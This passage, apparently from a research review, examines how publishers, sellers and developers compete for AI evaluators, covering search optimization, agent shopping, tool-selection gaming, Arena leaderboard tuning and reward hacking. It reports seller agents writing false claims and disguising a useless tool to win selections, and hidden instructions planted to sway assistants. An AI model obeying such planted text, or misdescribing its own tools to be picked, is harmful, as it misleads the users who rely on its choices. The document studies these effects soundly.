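- A statistical model picks the five features, out of 25 such as length and number of headings, that best distinguish the top tenth of pages from the rest.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites some of the other pages to resemble the winners on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts. Each page has about a 29% chance of a rewrite in each round.
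- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores every page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness at the start and after every fifth round.

A page's ranking appeal is how closely it resembles the current winners on the five features. The researchers ran the whole simulation five times and tracked the correlation between ranking appeal and judged quality:

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
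|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation between ranking appeal and quality fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Quality rose in retail, fell in books and barely changed in news and debate, and its average over the six domains went from 2.82 to 2.79. Although a page that never won would have been due for about six rewrites by then, the rewriting did readers very little good or harm. It mainly made ranking appeal a worse guide to quality, the kind of damage Frankel and Kartik's model predicts when contestants try to raise their scores.

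To test whether any rewriting would have had this effect, the researchers ran a control in which the rewriter targeted randomly chosen features instead of the winners'. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. This suggests that optimizing for rank caused most of the decline. But the control covered only three domains with three runs each, and in debate its correlation started at 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

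The falls are also small and uneven. The correlation was never above about 0.2, even at the start. In news it dropped to 0.074 by round 10, rose above its starting value to 0.191 by round 15, and then fell to 0.060. If the simulation had stopped at round 15, the correlation would have fallen in five domains instead of six.

Other checks support the set-up. Pages that the ranker cited in written answers outranked uncited ones about 85% of the time, so rank is a reasonable stand-in for citation. A separate model found invented material in only 3.4% of the rewrites. Three human raters scored 60 of the documents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the AI judge's, which is decent but imperfect agreement.

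Real publishers would have a harder time than the simulated ones in *CHASE*, who get a clear signal of what wins. Real publishers would also try to anticipate their rivals, and the search engine would change in response to what publishers do, while the ranker in *CHASE* stays fixed. The simulated publishers can rewrite at no cost, so the results don't show how much real ones would spend.

### GEO in practice

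By 2026, GEO was an established business. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied the websites and technical blogs of four firms that sell it (Profound, Goodie, AirOps and AthenaHQ). These firms cannot assume, as most academic experiments do, that the engine will read a client's page. They use language models to generate many versions of the questions customers might ask and to write material that answers each one. They publish this material on the client's site and on platforms that engines often cite, such as Reddit. They then keep querying the engines to see which sources the engines cite next.

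Much of this material is intended mainly for AI systems. C-SEO Bench tested one example, a summary placed at the top of a page to guide the language model. The summary was the most effective technique in the study, but it produced significant gains only for retail products and video games.

Some of the competition in 2026 was plain manipulation. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report of hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, which were meant to make assistants favour particular companies. They also cite an OECD-recorded incident in China in which planted material allegedly led AI systems to recommend fictitious or low-quality products. These cases, like the invented deodorant that ChatGPT recommended, do not show how common such manipulation is.

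It is also unclear how well ordinary GEO works outside the laboratory. None of the studies Martinez reviewed found a technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page or on what readers do next. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes a benchmark meant to narrow this gap in the evidence by publishing rewritten product pages on the open web and observing how real engines rank them.

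Many practitioners say optimizing for AI search just means writing better content, and they are partly right. Martinez finds that the most dependable ways to gain visibility are being relevant to the question and ranking well in the context. Clear definitions and figures that a model can easily extract may also help, and they are useful to human readers. Wen and colleagues agree that generative engine optimization (GEO) is not inherently harmful. In *CHASE*, retail pages scored better with a judge as they were optimized for rank, although the ranker had no access to the judge's scores.

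The claim is weaker as a description of what the competition rewards. Book pages in *CHASE* got worse under the same pressure, and the system that won the largest share in Sourirajan and colleagues' tests strayed furthest from its sources. Still, unlike manipulation, improvement helps readers even when everyone does it. If all five limescale pages add a properly tested soaking time, none gets cited more often, but the person descaling the kettle gets a better answer.

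## Competition to be chosen by AI buyers

An AI shopping agent reads listings and picks a product for its user, and some agents also pay for it. Agents choose software too. For example, an agent that needs a price from Amazon can call a *tool*, a program that fetches the data, and several vendors may offer similar tools. Each vendor writes the description of its own tool and gains traffic or fees when agents pick it.

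If a million shoppers' AI agents run on the same model, that model is the common evaluator for every seller they might buy from, so its habits matter a great deal to sellers. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to study these habits. Given the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted between products, and the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top row. A seller who had paid to tailor its listing to the preview would have had to redo that work for the new release.

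### How well AI buyers can choose

A perfect AI buyer would give sellers no reason to manipulate it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models such a buyer, which weighs true quality against price for every product on sale. In this model, making a product more eye-catching has no effect on what sells or at what price.

Real agents can come close to this when search works well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents question the agents of restaurants or contractors about what they offer. An order is worth its full value to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. Welfare is that value minus the price, added up over all customers. When each customer's agent started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest welfare possible.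 When the agents had to find businesses themselves, welfare was lower, but the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest suitable menu without checking the amenities.

The agents made worse choices when given longer lists of search results. Showing 100 results instead of three reduced welfare by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The third offer hardly ever won.

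Bansal and colleagues warn that this could start an arms race for response speed. The all-pay auction fits such a race well, because the fastest reply wins however small its lead. In this model, three equally profitable restaurants would together spend, on average, the whole profit from an order on replying faster. A diner gains almost nothing from a reply that comes a second sooner, so nearly all of this spending would be manipulation. However, the simulated businesses could not invest in speed, so the experiment shows that the incentive exists but not how much businesses would spend.

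Some businesses in the simulation tried false credentials and other manipulative text. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly resisted it, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent more of their customers' money to these businesses. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Better search can also affect prices. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper by several of the same researchers, finds that lower search costs help consumers, but that revealing more about each product during search can leave them worse off by weakening competition between sellers.

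### What one seller gains by rewriting

Allouah and colleagues also tested how much a seller can gain by rewriting a product's description for an AI buyer. They took eight listings in each of eight product categories, shuffled their positions on the page, and recorded what the buyer chose in 200 trials. They picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A second model, acting for that product's seller, was given the page and every product's market share and told to rewrite the description without inventing features. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, so that only the description had changed.

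| Buyer model | Average change in market share | Largest gain in any category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | +15.4 (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | +21.8 (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | +23.6 (phone cover) |

The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of cases, so a few large gains account for most of the average. The experiment did not measure whether shoppers ended up with better products, so it could not distinguish improvement from manipulation. It also did not measure the cost of rewriting, though one request to a language model is cheap.

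The researchers left open what would happen if several sellers rewrote their listings at once, but the softmax rule they fitted to the buyers' choices allows a rough estimate. If eight equally popular products each have 12.5% of sales, GPT-4.1's average gain raises a single rewritten product to 18.1%, so rewriting multiplies its softmax weight by 1.55. If all eight sellers rewrite, each is back at 12.5%. If only seven do, the eighth falls to 8.4%. As in AI search, the last seller still gains 4.1 percentage points by rewriting, although the eight together gain nothing.

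Star ratings enter the fitted rule directly, as in the softmax rule, but the number of reviews enters as a logarithm. A product's chance of selection is therefore proportional to its number of reviews raised to the power r, which is 0.42 with Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 with GPT-4.1. If eight equal sellers competed only by buying fake reviews at a fixed price per review, this would be a Tullock contest, and together they would spend 36%, 44% or 65% of the prize, depending on the buyer model. The researchers chose the logarithm in advance, so their results don't show that Tullock's rule fits review counts better than softmax does.

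Rewriting had much larger effects in experiments with software tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two identical tools, except that one had an extra line saying it was the best for the job and should be preferred. Two models used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. The researchers call the cost of such an edit negligible. They also set edited tools against each other. Across ten models, a tool with assertive wording was used correctly in 36.8% of cases, almost level with the 38.3% for a rival that combined several edits.

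Assertive wording does more harm when agents give little weight to facts. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that two small OpenAI models gave a checkable specification about as much weight as a single superlative. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's chance of selection by about 43 percentage points. When a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, GPT-5.4-nano still picked it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with praise. Praise never had this effect when the tool covered the wrong region or language.

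### When every seller has an agent

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let all the sellers rewrite at once, using real tools. They took ten popular tools for collecting data from Amazon and ten for Instagram, and wrote 360 questions for each platform, such as what a particular product's bestseller rank is. Before the competition, they ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none.

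The competition lasted 20 rounds. In each round, a buyer agent picked a tool for each of the 360 questions, one at a time. It saw only the ten descriptions, in random order and under code names, and its instructions gave the same price for every tool. The buyer was either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

After each round, a seller agent for each tool could rewrite that tool's description. The agent received a real sample of the tool's output, every tool's current description, and the number of times buyers had picked each tool. Its stated objective was to be selected more often in the next round, with no mention of rivals or honesty.

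Under all five seller models, the descriptions came to promise more data that the tools usually failed to return. The vendors' own Amazon descriptions averaged 0.4 such claims each. By the last five rounds, the average was 0.9 to 1.6 under four of the models and 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows how this affected buyers and the most capable tool. Ranges cover the two buyer agents.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Questions answered, Amazon | Best tool's share, Amazon | Questions answered, Instagram | Best tool's share, Instagram |
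|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 87–89% | 63% | 74–80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 70% | 78–92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93% | 49% | 89–92% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 47% | 90–93% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 21% | 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31% | 11% | 40% | 16% |

Under the first four models, the rewriting was partly an improvement. Sellers replaced vague promises with lists of what their tools returned, which often helped buyers pick a suitable tool. The best tool usually lost customers to other capable tools, so buyers lost little or nothing.

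The Gemini sellers copied the most popular descriptions until all ten descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of the questions. Because the list was in random order, they did hardly better on Amazon than the 28% they would have got by guessing. A quarter to two fifths of the choices went to tools that could answer almost no questions, which no buyer had chosen at the start.

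One of these tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the questions. Claude Code never selected it while its description was accurate. After the seller agent presented it as a tool for collecting product data, Claude Code selected it as many as 53 times a round. The seller agent twice went back to describing a contact database, and both times the selections stopped until it copied the product tools again.

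An all-pay auction with a cap on effort fits this outcome. A 300-character description has room for only so many claims. Suppose that making all of them costs m and the prize is V. If m is less than V/n, each of the n sellers makes every claim it can, because one that claims less is sure to lose. They all tie, the buyer picks at random, and each seller expects to earn V/n − m. Total spending, nm, may be a tiny part of the prize even though the contest has left the buyer with no basis for choosing between sellers.

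Tang and colleagues measured the cost of the effort, but only in computing. At list prices, each turn by a Gemini seller cost about 1.1 cents, so ten sellers spent about 11 cents a round competing for 360 selections. If a selection was worth one cent to a seller, the dissipation rate was only about 3%. Claude Code, the buyer, used about 3 cents of computing for each choice, and on Amazon it had about 200 more unanswered questions per round than with the original descriptions. This wasted about $6 of computing a round, over fifty times what the sellers spent, not counting what the answers were worth to users.

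In a shorter run on Amazon, the researchers tested a remedy by adding a sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return. Buyers' success averaged 94% in the later rounds, compared with 41% under the original instruction. When the instruction instead said that the vendor's revenue depended entirely on being selected, success fell to 30%. The added sentence works only if vendors choose to include it, and the vendor of a useless tool earns more without it.

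Tang and colleagues propose, but did not test, that a store could take the decision away from vendors by publishing what each tool returned in past use. Wang tested a simpler change. When listings gave numerical limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49% when the limits were in prose alongside praise for the weaker tool. Sellers might still compete over the fields. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) found that how a listing sets out the inputs a tool needs can affect selection more than the tool's name.

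Buyers in the experiment also couldn't see vendors' names or usage figures, which real stores show and which might have helped them avoid the useless tools. Every seller in a given market used the same model, which probably made their descriptions converge faster than if they had used different models.

### A famous brand among unknown ones

When listings become alike, an AI buyer has to choose by something else, which was list order in the tool markets and may be brand familiarity for consumer goods. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend a skincare product from a list of ten, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When the specifications were identical, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. But the preference was weak, since an invented brand won about half of direct comparisons once its rating was 0.075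 stars higher.

The researchers then tested pure manipulation by giving some of the invented brands a false claim of clinical evidence, which was worth as much as an extra 0.17 stars. They say that such a claim costs nothing to write, but they did not measure its cost, which in a real market could include legal penalties. The next table shows how often the models recommended the famous brand, which never made such claims. The predicted shares use the formula common to the Tullock and softmax rules, with the weight of a claim taken from the case of one challenger.

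| Challengers with the claim | Famous brand's predicted share | Famous brand's actual share | Actual share of each challenger with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 2.7% | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Neither rule can explain these results. Under both, a brand that changes nothing can only lose share when its rivals make more effort, but here the famous brand recovered as more challengers made the claim. A claim seems to have helped a product only while it distinguished that product from others. The formula predicted shares in AI search to within a percentage point, but the competing pages in that case used a mixture of techniques, while these challengers all made the same kind of claim. The formula may therefore be less accurate as sellers copy one another more closely.

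Once a rival made the claim, challengers without it received no recommendations in 1,414 trials, a result Chu and Hou emphasize in describing the competition as similar to a prisoner's dilemma. But those challengers had received none before anyone made the claim either, so they lost nothing by staying out. When all nine challengers made the claim, each won 0.7% of the recommendations. They would be worse off than at the start only if the claim cost more than 0.7% of the prize. If it cost 4%, about six challengers would make it and together spend about a quarter of the prize.

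The famous brand does far better against nine manipulators than against one, so it has little reason to object if a cheap tool puts the same claims on every challenger's page. It would still want to stop the first challenger to make them. The experiment did not test cases where the famous brand makes such claims too.

### Who keeps the savings

Sellers can also respond to AI buyers by changing their prices. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated 30 car-rental markets, each with six sellers run by a language model. The sellers charged a daily rate of about $70 and recovered their costs through a refuelling fee and an optional extra that renters had to cancel online. Half the renters then got an AI assistant that could cancel the extra.

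Assistants saved their users $13.70 per day when sellers' terms were frozen and $8.70 when sellers could respond. Sellers responded by cutting their fees but raising the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered about 55% of the lost fee revenue, with a wide margin of error. In theory, renters without assistants should pay for the others' savings, and a simpler model with rule-following sellers had predicted that they would pay an extra $3.60 a day. In the simulation, their spending rose by $0.38, give or take $0.94, which is not a detectable increase.

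About $5 of the remaining $8.70 came from lower bills and is mostly a transfer from sellers to renters. The other $3.70 came from renters who, without an assistant, would have failed to book a car and paid for taxis. However, the simulated renters read the small print on 83% of days, while tracking of real shoppers suggests that at most 1% do.

Neither the Tullock contest nor the all-pay auction fits this market well, because the sellers competed mainly on price, and a price cut transfers money to the buyer. Sellers could also earn a badge for disclosing their fees, which is an improvement. Or they could make the extra harder to cancel, which protects the revenue behind a misleadingly low daily rate and is closer to manipulation. The simulation charged sellers for customer complaints but not for setting up these obstacles, so it can't show how much they would spend on them. Sellers would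 have good reason to set them up, since requiring renters to cancel by phone cut the assistants' success rate from 97% to at most 13%.

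## Competition for scores in AI training and on leaderboards

When a leaderboard determines which models customers try first, AI developers are in much the same position as kettle sellers, because they can tune a model to the leaderboard's tests and judges. Two other competitions take place during training. Outsiders try to get material into the text a model learns from, hoping that the model will later favour them. A model's own answers to a question also compete for reward from a single automated grader. It is doubtful whether contest theory applies to these answers because, unlike developers and outsiders, they spend no resources to compete.

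### How votes become ratings

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Many other benchmarks use a language model as the common evaluator instead of people, but developers have similar reasons to optimize for either.

Arena cannot simply count wins, because a model may have met weak opponents. It fits the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a rating θ and takes the chance that A beats B to be

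1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes how the site samples pairs of models, collects votes and orders the models by their fitted ratings. A model's chance of winning a vote follows the softmax rule for two contestants, with the rating as the score. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of votes.

A single vote between two good models is therefore nearly a coin toss, but a ranking built from thousands of votes is not. A rating based on n votes against similar, well-measured opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points. If one model is truly 10 points better than another:

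| Votes for each model | Standard error of each rating | Chance that the better model ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 74% |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 87% |
| 30,000 | 2 points | Over 99.9% |

Collecting more votes makes the ranking more accurate, but it also moves the contest closer to an all-pay auction, where any lead is enough to win.

A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the list. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model most helped a given contestant's rank. The contestant usually rose by one to seven places, but one jumped from 19th to 4th. Removing a whole family, such as Anthropic's Claude models, moved other models by up to four places. Under the softmax rule, a third contestant should not affect the odds between two others, so these shifts are a sign that the rule fits the votes imperfectly. The shifts also give developers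 a reason to enter clones. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* tries to counter this by correcting scores based on each developer's ranking of its own models.

### Testing many versions in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site. They found that some large developers tested many versions of a model anonymously and published a score only for the one they released. In the first three months of 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

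A developer can gain from testing several versions and publishing the best score even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score high by luck. With 3,000 votes each, the luckiest of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points above its true rating on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. With margins that wide, chance alone would put two identical copies about 12 points apart on average. But a developer can still benefit from this noise by publishing the higher score.

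The two sides disagree more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that truly differ in quality. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions cannot lower the expected best score. Arena objects in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ. Arena simulated identical versions instead and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

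Arena also argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good defence if the version voters like best is also the most useful one, which the Llama 4 case gives some reason to doubt. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard separately. Willison also complained that Arena's reply avoided the paper's main point, that choosing which score to publish rewards developers for gaming the system.

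Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased versions of a model and withdraw them. A released model's score now stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the benefit of luck, because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat, but developers still benefit from having picked the version that voters prefer.

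If all private versions are equally promising and each developer can use its best score, a developer that tests 27 has a 27 in 28 chance of beating a developer that tests one. Arena says any developer may test as many as its capacity allows. Equal access is fairer, but it also gives every developer a reason to test more versions, and each test uses computing and volunteers' time.

### Who gets the data

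Private versions also give developers data, because a developer that serves its own model sees the prompts visitors send it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Cohere went from one private version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena objected that the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about which models count as open. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

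The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data to measure how much Arena data helps. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, so the result does not show that human voters would be equally impressed. The experiment still shows how far a developer can raise its score with a common AI evaluator by training on similar questions. Performance on other tasks improved little, so much of this effort looks like manipulation, although people who ask Arena-style questions may well get better answers.

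### When tuning leaves the ranking intact

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) ask whether a benchmark can still rank models correctly when every developer tunes for it. They assume that each model has an underlying quality, and that its developer can use resources to raise its benchmark score without changing that quality. Developers' rewards depend only on how their models rank.

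They prove that any pure-strategy equilibrium ranks the models by quality. No developer tunes in such an equilibrium. The developer in last place has no reason to tune unless it can overtake someone. If it doesn't tune, the developer just above it keeps its place without tuning, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the list.

But this equilibrium exists only if overtaking the next model up would cost every developer more than the higher rank is worth. Chen and colleagues argue that current benchmarks generally don't meet this condition. If a developer can spend $20 to reach a higher rank worth $100, it will, and its rival will then respond.

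They do not study mixed strategies, but the all-pay auction gives an answer for two developers. Let V be the value of first place and h the cost to the weaker developer of drawing level. Suppose that each further point costs both developers the same. As in the auction between unequal sellers, the stronger one earns its advantage on average, here h, and the weaker one earns nothing. Total spending therefore averages V − h, and the weaker model comes first with probability (1 − h²/V²)/2. For a prize of $100:

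| Cost of drawing level (h) | Average total spending | Weaker model comes first |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 50% |
| $20 | $80 | 48% |
| $50 | $50 | 37.5% |
| $80 | $20 | 18% |
| $100 | $0 | 0% |

A modest lead in quality barely protects the better model. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on old tests where all the leading models score high and on very hard tests where they all score low, because the gaps between models are small on both.

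Their remedy, *tune-before-test*, is to train every model on the same task data before scoring it. Each model then has little left to gain from more tuning, which raises h. They tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Without the shared training, a developer could change the ranking with 18 additional training steps. After 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would need 384,668. That figure is a rough estimate because it comes from extending curves fitted to much shorter runs. The evaluator must also pay to train every entry, and developers of closed models would have to allow that training.

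Chen and colleagues find that large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks cause wasteful competition, so rewards that fall gradually with rank are safer. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for contests where people can also do useful work. In its model, contestants divide their effort between creative work, which depends on expertise, and mechanistic work, such as trying many settings by brute force. Competition pushes weaker contestants to do too much mechanistic work, and larger prizes for the top places encourage more creative work. The two results are compatible because in Chen and colleagues' model, money can buy only tuning for the benchmark, so a weak incentive is best.

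Qiu and colleagues also examined nearly 1,500 programs from machine-learning competitions held on Kaggle before ChatGPT was released. Stronger contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about as many mechanistic techniques. The model predicts that once AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, all contestants will rely on such work and their scores will no longer show who is more able.

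### The leaderboard investment game

In the model of Raman and colleagues, by contrast, investment always produces real capability. Developer i's payoff, its win rate minus its costs, is

uᵢ = average over rivals j of Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(total investment)

Here θᵢₖ is its capability in skill k, wₖ is the weight of that skill in the evaluation, and σ converts a lead in capability into a chance of winning a comparison.

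In one example, the first developer is four times as productive in mathematics as in coding, and the second is the reverse. In equilibrium, each invests one unit in its stronger skill, at a cost of 1/18 of the maximum win rate. Each then wins two thirds of the comparisons in its stronger skill and one third in its weaker one. Because the skills have equal weight, each wins half overall. They would also have won half if neither had invested, so the developers gain nothing from competing, but users now have one model that is better at mathematics and another that is better at coding.

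The game can also become unstable if the evaluator is too sharp. Suppose capability rises one for one with investment, each unit costs α, and the win rate follows a logistic curve with sharpness τ. When two developers are level, another unit raises the win rate by τ/4. Raman and colleagues show that no pure equilibrium exists when τ/4 is greater than α, because a developer that is behind can always gain by overtaking its rival. In Hirshleifer's example of two contestants who make no effort, τ/4 equals α.

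They then analyzed Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. For 12 developers, they compared how far each had trailed the best rival in a category with how much its next leading model improved in that category. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement (a catch-up coefficient of 0.48). The estimate adjusts for each developer's usual strength in each category and for general progress in that category over time.

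Noise in the ratings could produce this pattern by itself, because a model with an unluckily low rating appears to have both a large gap and a large improvement afterwards. But correcting for this only reduced the coefficient from 0.487 to 0.480. In a separate check that compared random halves of 116,257 votes, noise alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10.

These checks account for luck in the voting but not in training. If one release does badly at coding by chance, the next will probably do better even if its developer makes no special effort to catch up. The coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate response to rivals than it looks. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the improvement.

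They also found that models are getting closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage shrank by:

- 53% over the 10th-ranked model
- 61% over the 20th
- 66% over the 50th

The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so this is not just a few companies releasing more models.

All this is consistent with strong competition, but it is not evidence of waste. A developer that catches up in coding may have built a model that writes better code, which helps its users even if every rival does the same. Arena's ratings cannot separate such gains from tuning to voters' tastes, and the data do not include developers' spending. Estimating waste would require that spending data and the same models' results on tasks that no developer had tuned for.

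If the narrowing gaps make it cheaper for one developer to overtake another, h falls in the all-pay auction above. Developers would then spend more on benchmark tuning, and users could infer less about quality from the order of the top models.

### Getting into the training data

A web page can influence an AI assistant's answer when the assistant retrieves it. If the page is in the training data, it can influence a model's answers even when the model does not search the web, and can keep doing so until the developer replaces the model. Because developers train on much of the same public web, one page may also influence several models.

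The payoff is much less certain, though. Suppose a seller pays $300 for material that has a 5% chance of reaching a model's training data. If it gets there, it raises the seller's chance of winning each recommendation by a tenth of a percentage point. With a prize of $100, the material adds half a cent to the seller's expected profit for each recommendation the model makes, so it pays for itself after 60,000 recommendations. That favours sellers in very large markets and groups with a political aim, who may value influence far more than a kettle seller does.

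Competitors here should also be less able to respond to one another than in AI search. A publisher can rewrite a page and query an answer engine the same week, but the page's effect on a trained model may not appear for months, and it is mixed with the effects of everything else the model learned. This makes it hard for rivals to tell which material worked and copy it.

The scale of such efforts is hard to measure in money. GEO firms post on sites such as Reddit to win citations, and those posts may later end up in training data at no extra cost. Counting planted pages would not show how much firms spend either, since under Tullock's rule they respond to cheaper writing by producing more pages for the same money.

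### Too much optimization against one grader

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found a regular pattern in how this training affects answer quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the pattern in terms of K, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. As K grows, true quality at first rises like the square root of K, then peaks and falls, even though training keeps raising the predicted score.

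A simple curve of this shape is a gain in quality of 4√K − K:

| Distance from the original model (K) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 0 |

A developer that trains to K = 9 pays for a lot of extra computing and ends up with the same quality it had at K = 1. The loss exceeds the computing bill because users also get worse answers than they would have at K = 4.

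The newer paper examines how the curve depends on the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and therefore how long a developer should let training continue. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

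### Is group-relative training a contest?

In *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four answers contained a trick that added 10 points, the advantages would be the same.

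This resembles the case of the kettle sellers whose manipulation cancels out, but an answer, unlike a seller, has no budget to cut and cannot stay out of an unprofitable contest. The developer pays for all the computing and chooses how many answers to generate, so contest theory cannot predict how much the developer will spend, and there is no dissipation rate to calculate.

The comparison also doesn't make the effort cancel out over time. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, it only measures which answers are good by subtracting the average, and training still pushes the model towards higher scores overall. That is an improvement if the grader is right, but if it is wrong, a trick can spread without anyone spending money on it. For example, if a model uses a trick in 10% of its answers and each round of training doubles the odds of the trick appearing, it appears in 78% of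 answers after five rounds. This kind of selection is more like the spread of careless research methods in Smaldino and McElreath's model than like an auction.

According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), training can settle only when every answer the model still gives does about as well against the group as a randomly chosen answer, within a margin set by the penalty for moving away from the original model. A seller's mixed strategy satisfies a similar condition, since every amount the seller might spend must yield the same expected profit. But the penalty is a term in a formula the developer chose and, unlike a seller's spending, doesn't use up a resource.

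Group-relative training becomes a contest if the grader only picks winners and the developer penalizes something in the answers, such as length. Suppose a grader that favors padding chooses between two answers. The winner gets a reward of 1, an answer with x units of padding loses 0.01x², and the sharpness is β = 0.2. If training subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, it settles at 5 units of padding in each answer, and the two penalties add up to half the winner's reward. The same model wrote both answers, so it wins exactly half the comparisons however much it pads, and it would do better with no padding. Training does not reach that outcome because it credits each answer separately.

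Two independent sellers facing the same grader and costs would stop at 2.5 units of padding and use up only an eighth of the prize. The group average causes the difference. A winning answer also lowers its sibling's reward, so winning counts double relative to the cost of padding.

### Publishers that train their own writers

A publisher can train a model to write for a particular ranker. *RLRF* did this with small open models. It had a model write competing documents, paired the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked, and trained the model to prefer documents like the higher-ranked one. The losing drafts add no separate cost, but the publisher has to pay for the training.

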